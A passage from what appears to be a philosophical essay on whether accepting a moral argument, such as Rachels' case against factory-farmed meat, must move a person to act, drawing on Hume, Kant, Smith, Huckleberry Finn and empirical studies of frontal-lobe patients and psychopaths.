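| Gives up premise 1 | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Gives up premise 2 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
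| Comes to doubt both premises | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.05 |
| Moves part of the way on everything | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

The rule excludes only the first row and gives Neil no reason to prefer any of the others. In experiments, people's premises and feelings often shift together.

The more premises an argument has, the less it constrains people who are fairly sure of each one. Rachels' full argument has five premises, and someone who is 90% sure of each must give the conclusion a probability of at least 0.5, or about 0.59 if the doubts are independent of one another. So Martin could sincerely accept every premise and still be undecided about the conclusion. With ten premises at 0.9 the minimum falls to zero, and Neil could accept each of them while remaining 95% sure that the conclusion is false. Edgington's extreme case is a lottery with a million tickets. Each ticket is almost certain to lose,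 but it would be absurd to conclude that all of them will.

### How sure and how strongly felt

A "strong" conviction can mean one that someone is very sure of or one that someone feels intensely. Neil's 95% measures how sure he is. The two can differ. Kauppinen (2013) observes in *Intuition and Belief in Moral Motivation* that a person can be afraid of getting on a plane while believing it perfectly safe.

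A person's degree of belief shows mainly in what they will risk on it. In one of Edgington's examples, two people both think there won't be a storm, but only one takes his boat out, because he is almost certain and the other thinks it just more likely than not. Few people could say whether they are 90% or 85% sure of a moral premise, and Edgington treats exact numbers as a useful idealisation. Expressivists have a further problem with these numbers. Michael Smith argued in 2002 that a moral judgement can vary both in its certainty and in how much importance it gives to something, whereas a desire has only one kind of strength to account for both. If Neil's judgement is only an attitude, it isn't clear what his 95% measures.

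If Neil grows furious whenever anybody criticises his farm, that doesn't raise his 95% to 99%. It would only if his anger were evidence that the critics are wrong.

### Arguing from a conviction

*A Moorean defense of the omnivore?* (McPherson 2014) explains why running an argument backwards need not be a refusal to listen. In its example, four friends each work out how to split a restaurant bill. Three of them get $18.62 a head and the fourth gets $16.27. It is reasonable to think the fourth has made a mistake, even if nobody can say where. G. E. Moore famously answered sceptics in a similar way. He was more certain that he had hands than he was of the premises of any argument that he could not know it.

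Renford Bambrough applied the method to ethics in 1979. His example, recounted in *If Killing Isn't Wrong, Then Nothing Is* (Pleasants, 2015), was a child about to undergo painful surgery. We know that the child should have an anaesthetic, he argued, so any argument that there is no moral knowledge must be flawed. When two valid arguments have incompatible conclusions, *Moral Knowledge* recommends preferring the one whose premises were more plausible to begin with. The claim that enjoyment is better than excruciating pain is more obvious than the claim that nothing could be intrinsically motivating, so a philosopher should not give up the first because of the second.

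Williamson thinks this is bad for philosophy. What seems obvious to one person may not seem obvious to another, and someone with no opinion on the dispute will find a reasonable argument on each side and no way to choose between them. That seems right about many disputes, though probably not about the child.

McPherson then asks whether meat-eaters can answer Rachels as Moore answered the sceptic. Most people find it obvious that drinking a glass of milk is not wrong. They could argue that because Rachels' premises together conflict with this belief, at least one of the premises must be mistaken. McPherson judges such replies by how confident people are of the common-sense claim, how many non-philosophers share it, how many other beliefs they would have to give up with it, whether giving it up would mean distrusting their best methods of finding things out, and whether anything besides its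 truth explains why they believe it. Moore's claim that he has hands does well on all five criteria. The claim about milk gets modest support from confidence and popularity but does badly on the rest. For example, a person who became a vegetarian could keep nearly all of her other beliefs without having to distrust her eyesight.

Slightly better evidence on one side isn't enough to justify belief either. If one friend remembers that the kitchen in a flat was beige, and a slightly more observant friend remembers that it was yellow, you should bet on yellow but not believe it. McPherson accepts that meat-eaters and vegetarians might both be in this position, and suggests that people should then err on the side of caution and avoid what they have strong reason to think wrong.

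John Rawls gave the best-known account of how to choose between a principle and a conviction that conflicts with it. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he proposed moving back and forth between general principles and judgements about particular cases, revising whichever seems less secure, until they fit together. He called the result reflective equilibrium. He treated a few judgements, such as that racial discrimination is unjust, as provisional fixed points that any principle must fit, and later gave Lincoln's statement about slavery as an example.

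Rawls excluded from the process judgements that people make hesitantly, when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain. Neil makes his living from pigs, so his view of factory farming would not count. Judith's might not count either, since she is upset. Martin's would, although he may be calm only because he has not pictured the pens. Richard Brandt objected more generally that people who begin with prejudices and make them consistent will end up with consistent prejudices. Rawls could reply that every method has to start from something people already believe, but that does not help anyone tell which of their fixed points are prejudices.

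### Moral certainties

Some philosophers go further and hold that certain convictions should not be weighed against premises at all. They draw on *On Certainty*, the notes Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote at the end of his life. Wittgenstein thought that nobody could sensibly doubt that the earth existed long before they were born, because any ground for doubting it would be less certain than the belief itself.

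In 2008, Hans-Johann Glock complained of philosophers' "uncanny willingness to follow the argument wherever it leads". His example was Peter Singer's *Practical Ethics*, which he read as condoning the killing of some severely disabled infants, partly for the benefit of their families or society. Glock thought such a conclusion should have made Singer question his premises. *How Morality Can Be Absent from Moral Arguments* defends Glock by treating the wrongness of killing innocent people as a moral counterpart of Wittgenstein's certainties, so that any argument that concludes otherwise must contain a mistake.

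The obvious objection is that people were once certain the sun went round the earth, and Singer may be to morality what Galileo was to astronomy. Drawing on Sabina Lovibond and Raimond Gaita, the paper argues in reply that Galileo had new evidence, and that morality has no discoveries of that kind. Moral views do change radically, but a proposed change has a chance only if it grows out of existing certainties. For example, if killing people is wrong, and animals resemble people in the ways that matter, then killing animals may be wrong too. On this view, Rachels argued in the right way, since he started from something his readers already condemned.

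Pleasants makes the stronger claim that we cannot sensibly doubt, explain or even assert the wrongness of killing an innocent person who threatens nobody. Philosophers do try to explain it, and one paper proposes that killing is wrong because it causes "universal and irreversible disability". Audiences tend to laugh when Pleasants reads such explanations to them.

Part of the trouble with these explanations may be that they are less certain than the convictions they are meant to explain. Someone who is 99.9% sure that murder is wrong, and 80% sure of a theory about disability, does not get her confidence from the theory. If she offered the theory as her reason, she would misdescribe her own conviction. This bears on whether an argument can express a conviction, because the deepest convictions are often more certain than any premises available to support them. But the difference in certainty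 can't be the whole reason people laugh at these explanations. An account of why the sky is blue is less certain than the fact that it is blue, and nobody finds that funny. Pleasants thinks people laugh because the explanations are so slight compared with the wrong they are meant to explain, which seems a better diagnosis.

### The slaveholder's certainty

Many slaveholders were certain that slavery was permissible. If certainty entitles people to reject an argument, it apparently entitled these slaveholders to reject the abolitionists' arguments. Robert Brice and Stefan Rummens, critics of Pleasants, infer from slavery and Nazi Germany that moral certainties are local to particular societies.

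Pleasants replies that these societies shared our certainty that killing is wrong but differed over the exceptions. Germans under the Nazis learned to see whole groups of people as dangerous and less than persons, while still thinking it wrong to kill those they recognised as persons. Slave-owning societies could see that slaves suffered, but took slavery to be natural and inevitable. He compares this to how people today feel sorry for the starving, regret that they can't help, and change the subject.

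This may well be true, but it makes the certainty much less useful in an argument. If a slaveholder can be completely certain that it is wrong to kill the innocent, that certainty doesn't settle whom the principle covers, which is usually what people are arguing about. Singer could also agree that killing innocent people is wrong and say that his cases are exceptions. Glock would then have to explain why they are not, and that would take the kind of argument he had hoped to do without.

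Cora Diamond and David Wiggins held that, once one has thought the matter through, there is "nothing else to think but that slavery is unjust and insupportable", just as there is nothing else to think but that 7 + 5 = 12. Deininger and Grimm (2024), in *Certainties and the Bedrock of Moral Reasoning*, object that people can still follow the pro-slavery writings of the 1830s, repugnant as they are, whereas "7 + 5 = 11" is gibberish. They think that only formal moral rules are beyond all doubt, such as the rule that equals should be treated equally. For example, everyone at the table knows that a parent who cuts a birthday cake into unequal slices has to give a reason. But a slaveholder could have accepted the rule of equal treatment and denied that slaves were his equals.

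McPherson offers a more promising answer by asking where the slaveholder's certainty came from. A man whose family lived by slavery would have found it very painful to believe that slavery was monstrous, so he was likely to think it acceptable whether it was or not. McPherson calls this status quo rationalization. May and Kumar (2018), in *Moral Reasoning and Emotion*, describe experiments that show something similar on a small scale. People had to give a pleasant task either to themselves or to a stranger, and could toss a coin in private to decide. About 90% of those who tossed the coin got the pleasant task, so some must have fudged the result. Those who disregarded the toss rated their choice as more moral than did people who took the pleasant task without tossing.

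The same suspicion applies to Neil and to anyone who likes bacon. Judith's conviction is harder to explain away like this, because it is inconvenient to her. That counts somewhat in its favor, but people can also make sacrifices for terrible beliefs, and Hare's fanatic was willing to die for his.

### Whether a feeling can be evidence

Judith's confidence in the premise that a taste cannot justify great suffering seems to come from the horror she felt when she pictured the calves. Kauppinen argues that such feelings resemble the way things look. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even after one has measured them. How they look is therefore not a belief, though it is a reason for belief if one knows nothing to the contrary. Similarly, an act can feel wrong to someone who believes that it isn't. Kauppinen already thought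 it wrong to bomb civilians, but reading what survivors of Hiroshima had seen raised his confidence and made the opposing arguments seem shallow.

Sabine Döring and Christine Tappolet have defended the perceptual theory of emotion, on which emotions are perceptions of value, or at least very like them. Fear presents a dog as dangerous much as sight presents it as brown, without any inference from premises. Philosophers have often assumed something like this in their arguments. In *Arguments from Emotion*, Pence lists four uses they have made of emotions, one of which is to reveal facts about the world, and judges that this idea may be correct. If emotions do reveal facts, then Judith's horror supports her premise as seeing rain supports the belief that it is raining.

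Michael Brady objected in *Emotional Insight* (2013) that emotions, unlike perceptions, need reasons of their own. "I can see it" is a good answer if someone asks why you think a dog is brown, but "I'm afraid of it" is not a good answer if they ask why you think it is dangerous. You have to mention its teeth, or that it bit the postman. But those facts are enough to show that the dog is dangerous, so the fear seems to add nothing. Hitchcock's account of emotions as conclusions has a similar implication. If injustice is what makes anger legitimate, an angry person can't use the anger to prove the injustice. Brady thought emotions are valuable for another reason: they keep our attention on a thing until we have found out whether the feeling was justified, as Judith's horror has done for her.

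Brady seems right about what Judith can say to Martin, who will want to hear about the calves and not about her. But Brady may underrate how useful the feeling can be to her as evidence. An experienced nurse sometimes feels uneasy about a patient before she can say why, and her colleagues would be foolish to ignore it. Suppose that half the patients on her ward are getting worse, and that she feels uneasy about 80% of those and 20% of the others. Then 80% of the patients who make her uneasy are getting worse, so her unease about a patient should raise the estimated probability that the patient is getting worse from 0.5 to 0.8. If she felt uneasy about every patient, her unease should not change the estimate.

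Judith's horror could be evidence in the same way, provided she feels it more often at wrongs than at other things. She might feel just as much horror watching a vet operate on a calf to save its life. A hospital can check the nurse's record against what happened to her patients, but nobody can check Judith's without relying on other moral judgements, many of which also rest on feeling. A defender of the perceptual theory can fairly reply that we check our eyes against other perceptions too, but eyesight agrees with touch, tape measures and other people's eyesight much more reliably than one person's moral feelings agree with another's.

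### Explaining feelings away

A debunking argument is meant to show that a person would have had a particular feeling or intuition whether or not it was correct. McPherson's explanation of the slaveholder's certainty is an example. Peter Singer and the psychologist Joshua Greene have made a more ambitious one against a whole class of moral intuitions.

They began from two stories about a runaway trolley that will kill five people. In one, a bystander can switch it to a track where it will kill one person. In the other, the only way to stop it is to push a man off a footbridge into its path. Most people accept switching the trolley but reject pushing the man. May and Kumar report that Greene's brain scans showed more activity in areas associated with emotion when people considered up-close harms such as the push, and more in areas associated with calculation when they considered cases like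 the switch. Singer argued in 2005 that evolution explains the difference. Our ancestors could kill by pushing and hitting but had no trolleys to divert, so we recoil only from the older methods. He thought that how long a method of killing has been available makes no moral difference, so we should disregard the recoil and ask how many people will die. This would also answer Glock, since repugnance at a conclusion would be no reason to doubt the premises.

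The psychology is disputed. According to May and Kumar, Guy Kahane and colleagues think the dilemmas really contrast intuitive with counterintuitive judgements, and that people who would push the man are not showing impartial concern for everyone's welfare.

Selim Berker's 2009 reply would apply even if Greene were right about the brain. To dismiss the reaction to the footbridge case, Singer and Greene have to assume that it responds to something morally irrelevant, such as physical closeness. No brain scan could show that closeness is morally irrelevant. If they know this, they know it by intuition, from thinking about cases. Pointing out that evolution produced the reaction doesn't help, because evolution presumably also helped produce the belief that suffering is bad, which Singer needs. Singer and Greene are therefore also using one conviction to argue against another, and they have to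 show that theirs is more secure.

It would be difficult to dismiss Judith's horror in the same way, on the ground that a vivid picture of a calf in a pen produced it. A critic would have to show that the picture's content is irrelevant to whether a taste can justify the suffering, even though the picture shows that suffering.

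## Thought experiments and patients: accepting a conclusion without being moved

Picturing the calf in its pen made Judith surer of a premise, and it also made her stop eating meat. Martin accepted the same conclusion and finished his sandwich. Whether he can really have accepted it depends on how moral judgements are connected with motives. Three claims about this are each plausible, but they seem unable to be true together:

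1. Moral judgements are beliefs.
2. Anyone who sincerely judges an act right or wrong necessarily has some motivation to act accordingly.
3. Beliefs alone never motivate anyone.

If claims 1 and 3 are true, Martin's judgement can't move him without something else, such as a desire. A person might lack that desire, and then claim 2 is false.

Claim 2 is motivational internalism, which externalists deny. It requires only some motivation, however weak. Wang (2023), in *In Defense of Emotion-Based Approach to Moral Motivation*, gives the example of a woman who thinks it wrong to cheat on her partner but has an affair with a colleague anyway. Internalists can accept this as long as her judgement gave her some inclination to keep away from him. A counterexample has to be someone who makes a moral judgement and feels no inclination at all to act on it.

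### Hume and Kant on reason and motives

Claim 3 comes from Hume. He argued in the *Treatise* that reason only works out relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, and discovers causes and effects. A merchant can add up what he owes a supplier, but the total won't lead him to do anything unless he wants to pay. A cook can infer that a pan is hot, but she would still pick it up if she didn't care about burns. In both cases, reasoning directs a desire the person already has.

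Hume's second argument was that a passion does not represent anything. A man's anger no more represents the world than his thirst does, or his being over five feet tall, so it can't be true or false, and reason can't contradict it. He then used claim 3 against claim 1, arguing that because morality influences what people do and reason alone does not, the rules of morality are not conclusions of reason.

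The second argument is the weaker one. Unlike thirst, anger can be about something, as when a driver is angry *that* the car in front didn't signal. Modern followers of Hume rely more on the contrast between beliefs, which are supposed to fit the world, and desires, which the world is supposed to fit. They say a single state could not do both. Margaret Little replied in 1997 that it could if it did so towards different things. Judith's state of mind might be both a belief that the calf's suffering ought to stop, which is supposed to fit the world, and a desire that it stop, which the world is supposed to fit.

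Kant agreed that people who act morally have feelings about it, but he denied that the feeling has to come first. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he described respect for the moral law as a feeling that reason itself produces. According to the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), a man who compares his conduct with the moral law painfully loses some of his high opinion of himself, but he also comes to respect the standard that humbled him. Kant quoted the French writer Fontenelle, who said that he bowed to a great nobleman but his mind did not. Kant added that his own mind bowed, whether he liked it or not, to any humble man who was more honest than he was.

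If Kant is right, Judith's conclusion could have caused her shame about what is in her fridge. Hume could reply that she cared about animals all along, and only learned from the argument what her caring required. Watching Judith probably wouldn't show which of them is right, since both expect a decent person to feel something on reaching such a conclusion. Kant admitted that he could not explain how a law by itself moves the will, and thought that no human being could.

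### Which claim to give up

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) sorts modern theories by the claims they reject. Expressivists reject claim 1 because they think a moral judgement is itself a motivating attitude. Peter Railton and David Brink are externalists and reject claim 2. John McDowell rejects claim 3. He thinks that a virtuous person's view of a situation is enough to move her, and that other people's desires cloud their view of it. Russ Shafer-Landau rejects both 2 and 3. Michael Smith tries to keep all three by restricting claim 2 to people who are practically rational. He thinks that to judge an act right is to believe that one would want oneself to do it if one were fully rational, so someone who has the belief but not the desire fails by her own standards.

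These theories would explain Martin differently if he felt no reluctance whatever:

| View | Claim rejected | What has happened to Martin |
|---|---|---|
| Expressivism | 1 | He has not judged that buying the meat is wrong |
| Externalism | 2 | He has judged that it is wrong, but lacks a desire that most people have |
| McDowell | 3 | He does not see the situation as a virtuous person would |
| Shafer-Landau | 2 and 3 | His belief could have moved him by itself, but something, perhaps exhaustion, prevented it |
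| Smith | None, but 2 covers only rational people | He is being irrational, or he has not really made the judgement |

Jon Tresan has pointed out that all three claims could be true as they stand if a belief only *counts* as a moral judgement when some motivation accompanies it, wherever the motivation comes from. Similarly, a man only counts as a husband if he has a spouse, though nothing about him produces the spouse. This removes the contradiction, but claim 2 then becomes a rule about what to call a belief, and it no longer helps to explain why an argument that changes someone's beliefs should change what they do.

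### The amoralist and the depressed

An amoralist makes moral judgements but is completely indifferent to them. Externalists say that such people are easy to imagine, so they must be possible. In a 1999 paper, Sigrún Svavarsdóttir imagined one in detail. Virginia, who has risked her social position to help a victim of political persecution, urges Patrick to help another victim, which he could do at no risk. He agrees that he is morally obliged to help but says he can't be bothered. He explains that he doesn't care to concern himself with such things, and that the effort isn't the problem. He never shows any regret.

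Patrick might be lying, depressed, or more troubled than he lets on, but he might also mean what he says. Svavarsdóttir objected that internalists rule out this last explanation before looking at any evidence, so it is up to them to show why it is impossible.

A common reply, which goes back to Hare, is that Patrick uses "obliged" as if in quotation marks, to mean what other people call obligatory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with an unrepentant criminal who tells a judge that he knows he did "wrong" because he wants a shorter sentence. This fits the criminal, who has a reason to pretend, but Patrick has no such reason. If he had wanted to get rid of Virginia, he could have told her that strangers were not his responsibility.

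A study that Jesse Prinz cites gives internalists some support. People read about someone who says that smoking marijuana is morally wrong, but who smokes it without guilt and has nothing against others who do. Most of them thought that this person did not really believe it was wrong. They also read about a smoker who said that it was not wrong, but who felt guilty and disapproved of others who smoked. Most thought that this person did believe it was wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the study only shows what ordinary people think. However, internalists usually present their view as a claim about the ordinary concept of a moral judgement, and what ordinary people think is relevant to that claim. A different weakness is that only a majority rejected unmoved moral judgement, when one would expect nearly everyone to reject it if it were a contradiction, like a married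 bachelor.

Depression is a harder case for internalists. In 1996 Alfred Mele described a woman who has looked after her sick uncle for years because she thinks it her duty. After her husband and children die in a plane crash, she becomes depressed. She still believes she ought to help her uncle, but she has no motivation at all to do it. It would be cruel and implausible to say she no longer understands what duty means. Most internalists now allow for cases like hers by restricting claim 2 to people who are rational or psychologically normal.

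The philosopher Adina Roskies warned that such restrictions can make the claim trivial. If being practically rational just means wanting to do what one judges best, then it is true by definition that rational people want to do so. Smith can avoid this problem only if he can defend his account of rationality on independent grounds.

The restriction doesn't cover everyone, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an aid worker who, after twenty years of helping the sick and poor, decides that she has done enough. She isn't ill, and she still judges that she ought to go on, but the judgement no longer moves her. Some internalists have therefore loosened the connection between judgement and motivation further, requiring only that a judgement be linked to others that do motivate, either the person's own earlier judgements or those of people around her. Martin easily meets this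 condition, because Judith is moved. But this kind of internalism no longer implies that an argument which convinces Martin must also move him.

### Huckleberry Finn's conclusion

Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn has the opposite difficulty. He is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that helping someone to steal is wrong and that Jim is Miss Watson's property, so he concludes that it is wrong to help Jim escape. He sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. Jim calls after him that Huck is the best friend he has ever had, and the only white gentleman who ever kept a promise to him. When Huck meets two men hunting for runaways, he tells them the man on the raft is white.

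Jonathan Bennett's *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974) treats this as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. Huck's principles and arguments are all on one side, and only his feelings are on the other. He never questions the principles, and he blames himself for being too weak to act on them. Bennett compared him with Heinrich Himmler, who told SS generals that mass murder was a hard duty for decent men and praised them for going through with it. Himmler's principles overcame whatever sympathy he felt. Bennett thought people should use their sympathies to check their principles, though he did not think sympathy should always win.

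Nomy Arpaly thinks Huck deserves more credit than this. In *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003) she argues that, in his time with Jim, Huck has come to see that Jim hopes and grieves just as Huck does. He never puts into words that Jim is a person like him, but recognizing it stops him from giving Jim up. On her reading, he acts for a good moral reason without knowing that it is one. Kauppinen reads the scene similarly, saying that turning Jim in just didn't seem right to Huck.

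Huck's conclusion does move him, since his conscience torments him and he gets into the canoe, so he is not a counterexample to internalism. But his case challenges the assumption that the arguments people accept show their deepest convictions. His only argument is for betraying Jim. If he has a deeply felt conviction, it is that he must not betray him, and he couldn't offer a single premise for it. It may not yet be a full conviction, because he has the feeling and the readiness to act but would deny holding the view.

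### Changing one's mind

Smith's main argument for internalism begins with people whom an argument does move. A friend of his from graduate school believed that it is always right to maximize happiness. Discussion gradually persuaded the friend that it is sometimes right to give extra help to one's family and friends, even when strangers would benefit more, and his motives changed along with his judgement.

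Internalists can say that the new judgement itself gave the friend his new motive. Externalists need to add a desire to explain the motive, and the desire has to be very general, because the friend's motives would have followed his judgement even if he had been persuaded of almost anything else. Smith thought that only a desire to do whatever is right would be general enough. In that case the friend helps his daughter because he wants to do what is right and has concluded that helping her is right.

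Kauppinen separates two complaints that Smith made about this. One is that it misdescribes the friend, who simply came to want to help his family. The other is that it gives a strange picture of a morally perfect person. Good people care directly about their children, fairness and other people's suffering. Smith wrote that caring about these things only because they are what morality requires is "a fetish or moral vice".

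Externalists have several replies. David Copp pointed out that the same man can want to do what is right and also love his daughter. Svavarsdóttir suggested that the wish to be moral may begin a change that direct concern later takes over. For example, a woman who dislikes her brother-in-law may realise that she owes him an apology and at first want only to do the right thing. That wish isn't fetishistic, and without it she probably wouldn't apologise. Other externalists propose that good people have a desire to *acquire* a direct concern for whatever is right. Kauppinen doubts that many people have such an elaborate desire.

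His own reply is to ask which argument changed the friend's mind. People usually argue against maximizing happiness by describing cases, such as a parent who neglects a child in order to do slightly more good for strangers. If a case like that changed how the friend felt, the feeling could have produced both the new belief and the new motive, so the belief need not have produced the motive. This seems the best of the replies, and it fits Rachels' method of starting with the civet cats. It also means that Smith's example can't show that accepting a conclusion is enough to move someone, because the premises may already have moved them.

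Smith also assumed that motives reliably follow judgements, at least in good and strong-willed people. Copp questioned how reliably they do. The philosophy professors who condemned eating meat reported eating it about as often as their colleagues, which is some evidence for Copp's doubts unless few of those professors are strong-willed.

### The tortoise and the missing step

Judith might try to move Martin by giving him another premise. Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) suggests why this may not work. Achilles offers the Tortoise a short argument about a triangle:

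- A. Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B. Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z. Therefore, the two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts premises A and B but does not yet see why he should accept the conclusion, Z. Achilles asks him to grant a further premise, C: if A and B are true, then Z must be true. The Tortoise grants it and asks why, given A, B and C, he should accept Z. Achilles now needs D: if A, B and C are true, then Z must be true. Months later, Achilles is still writing down new premises. The usual moral is that drawing a conclusion is something a person does, and adding premises is no substitute for doing it.

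Simon Blackburn applied this to action in *Practical Tortoise Raising* (1995), and his point also applies to eating meat. Martin grants that it is wrong to buy factory-farmed meat but keeps eating it. Judith says that if something is wrong, he has a reason not to do it. He grants that too. She says that this reason outweighs the pleasure of the sandwich, and that a sensible person does what the weightier reason supports. He agrees and keeps eating. Each step gives him another claim to accept, but accepting it doesn't make him stop. Blackburn agreed with Hume that deliberation can end in action only if the person brings something to it that facts and reason do not supply.

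A Kantian could use the comparison against Blackburn. The Tortoise fails to do what any reasoner does, and we call him unreasonable for that, not for lacking a desire. Perhaps Martin is unreasonable in the same way, because moving from "this is wrong" to putting down the sandwich is part of being reasonable in practice. To resist this, Blackburn needs a difference between the cases. One possible difference is that a person who never inferred anything from an "if" sentence would not understand the word "if", while it is less obvious that someone who is never moved by "wrong" fails to understand it. Internalists and externalists disagree about this last point. So the Tortoise's case shows that Judith needs something other than a premise, but it doesn't show whether she needs a desire.

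Aristotle's account of practical reasoning leaves no gap between accepting a conclusion and being moved by it, because he held that when people reason about what to do, the conclusion is an action. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, someone who thinks that everything sweet should be tasted, and that this is sweet, must taste it at once if he is able to and nothing prevents him. In *Movement of Animals*, a man who needs a cloak concludes that he must make one, and Aristotle says that this conclusion is an action. Scholars disagree about how literally to take him. People reach conclusions about what to do next month, and an action is neither true nor false, so it can't follow from premises in the way that logicians usually mean.

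Even so, Aristotle's description of weak-willed people fits Martin well. Aristotle wrote that they know what they should do only in the way that a drunk man reciting Empedocles knows what the verses mean. He also compared them to students who can string together the statements of a subject they don't yet know. The subject has to become part of them, he wrote, which takes time, and Martin has had only a lunch break to absorb the argument.

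### Two accounts that divide the question

Kauppinen thinks that internalists and externalists are each right about a different state of mind. Moral intuitions, his name for feelings in which an act appears right or wrong, motivate by their nature. Feeling that one has done something depraved makes one want to hide, and feeling that one has been unjust makes one want to make amends. Moral beliefs need not motivate. They often accompany motivation because an intuition has caused both, but a person can also infer a belief, or take it from someone else, without any intuition. On this account, Judith has both the intuition and the belief, Martin has only the belief, and Huck has only the intuition.

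Kauppinen adds that some beliefs put a person under rational pressure to act even without an intuition. Someone who fully grasps what it means to say that an act is wrong would be irrational not to be moved. But people can hold a moral belief without understanding it fully, as a child can believe that the earth is a sphere while knowing few of the consequences. He thinks the dispute has lasted so long because internalists tend to have vivid or well-understood judgements in mind, while externalists think of judgements that are neither.

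Linda Zagzebski argues in *Emotion and Moral Judgment* (2003) that the difference is one of degree. She begins with judgements people make on the spot, such as "That remark is rude" or "She is pitiful". She holds that to see someone as pitiful is already to feel pity. The judgement therefore expresses an emotion, but it is also true or false, because the person may not be pitiful. In her view, feeling and description form a single state that cannot be divided into a belief and a separate desire, so she rejects Hume's psychology.

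People also need to talk about the pitiful when they feel no pity. In the dark, someone can judge from a road sign's shape that it is red, without having any sensation of red. Similarly, someone can judge that a stranger in a news report is pitiful while feeling at most a faint copy of pity. A further step is to judge "I ought to help her". General words like "ought", "right" and "wrong" classify possible responses to the stranger rather than describe her. Zagzebski calls this process "thinning". The judgement tends to lose some of its power to motivate at each step, and depression or weariness can remove the rest.

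Zagzebski says that one reason for thinning judgements is to examine their logical consequences, which is often harder to do while feeling a strong emotion. If she is right, making a moral judgement fit for use as a premise also tends to weaken the feeling in it. "That's cruel", which Judith might say in front of the pen, comes near the start of this process, and "It is wrong to buy factory-farmed meat" comes at the end. An argument made entirely of sentences like the second would be a poor way to arouse feeling, though someone who already had the feeling could still express it with them. Zagzebski allows that some people acquire strong feelings about words like "duty", and many protesters plainly have them about "injustice". She also says she has not proved that the on-the-spot judgements come first.

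Both accounts assume that emotions motivate, which Jennifer Corns and Robert Cowan denied in 2021. They cited evidence from cognitive science that pleasure and pain can occur without motivation, and motivation without either. Wang replies that Zagzebski was relying on the tendency to act towards a goal that an emotion includes, not on how the emotion feels. Compassion, for example, disposes people to relieve suffering, and anger disposes them to get even. This is a fair defence, but it still has difficulty with moral despair, one of Corns and Cowan's examples. Someone who has given up hope of ever ending factory farming may feel terrible about it every day and yet be inclined to do nothing.

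### Patients with damage to the frontal lobes

Roskies argued in 2003 that some people do judge without being moved, namely patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the front of the brain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she described them as having normal intelligence and normal moral reasoning but failing to act on their judgements, and called them a "walking counterexample" to internalism. As evidence that they lacked motivation, she cited the absence of a skin-conductance response, the slight sweating of the palms that most people show when they see emotionally charged pictures.

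Roskies relied on other people's studies, which had tiny samples. Much of what researchers knew about such patients' moral reasoning came from one man, known as EVR, an accountant who had lost the tissue in an operation for a brain tumour. Jeffrey Saver and Antonio Damasio reported in 1991 that he reasoned about moral dilemmas at an advanced level. By then his business had failed and he had divorced twice. But he could also spend hours deciding where to have dinner, so his difficulty seems to have been with decisions in general.

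Critics have challenged nearly every step. Sweating is a sign of arousal, not motivation. An experienced nurse, for example, may change a dreadful dressing calmly and with great care. Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine argued that the patients are motivated when they make moral judgements. People who suffer this damage as adults are not usually violent, unlike some who suffer it in childhood. That could be because their moral judgements still restrain them, or it could just be habit.

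The patients' judgements may not be normal either. In 2007 Michael Koenigs and colleagues gave moral dilemmas to six of them and found that they were more willing than other people to approve of harming someone directly to save others, as in the footbridge case. Roskies herself wrote that year that the evidence was inconclusive because nobody had yet done the best-designed tests.

### Studies of psychopathy

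Psychopaths are the more familiar example of people who know that something is wrong and don't care. Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser drew that conclusion from a Dutch experiment in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (2010). They compared 14 psychopathic offenders with 23 other offenders and 35 men without convictions. Each man read 21 dilemmas and answered yes or no to whether he would do what each one described. All three groups said yes less often when the harm was up close than when it was at a distance, and the groups did not differ significantly. Yet in a separate test of stress, the psychopaths were the only group whose cortisol, a stress hormone, did not rise significantly.

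The title claims more than the experiment can support. With only 14 psychopaths, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. In 8 of the 11 dilemmas about harming someone up close for the benefit of others, the psychopaths were on average more willing to do it. The question "Would you?" also asks people to predict their behaviour rather than judge what is right. Cima and colleagues did not measure whether participants were motivated to act on their answers. They inferred the "don't care" from the psychopaths' crimes and flat emotions.

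Larger reviews also find that any difference in judgement is small. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies with a total of 4,376 participants. The correlation between psychopathy and unusual moral judgement was 0.14, so one accounted for about 2% of the variation in the other. In the unpublished studies, the correlation was only 0.03. But most of the samples were students or members of the public who had filled in personality questionnaires, so few participants were clinical psychopaths. The philosopher Larsen, citing this and two other reviews, concludes that there is little evidence that psychopaths cannot make moral judgements.

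Newer experiments suggest that the older dilemmas may have hidden differences in why people give the same answer. A person who says he would push the man off the footbridge may care a great deal about the five people on the track, or may have no objection to killing. Researchers can separate these by varying whether the act does more good than harm and whether a moral norm forbids it. *Psychopathy and Moral-Dilemma Judgment* did this with 443 people and found that those with more psychopathic traits gave less weight to moral norms. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of this method, describes an online study that asked some people what they themselves found acceptable and others what society would find acceptable. The results suggest that people high in psychopathy differ both in their own standards and in their understanding of society's. If so, they are not good examples of amoralists, because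 an internalist would expect someone who sees less wrong in an act than other people do to be less reluctant to do it.

The evidence that psychopaths don't care is also in doubt. In 2025 Larsen and three colleagues reviewed 66 studies of empathy in 5,711 people who had been assessed with the standard psychopathy checklist. Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster* reports that 89% of the 1,672 effects in those studies were not statistically significant. Many of the tests, though, asked people to describe their own empathy or to recognise emotions in photographs of faces, and a person can recognise someone's fear without caring about it. Still, the review makes it harder to assume that psychopaths lack the feelings that moral judgements usually involve.

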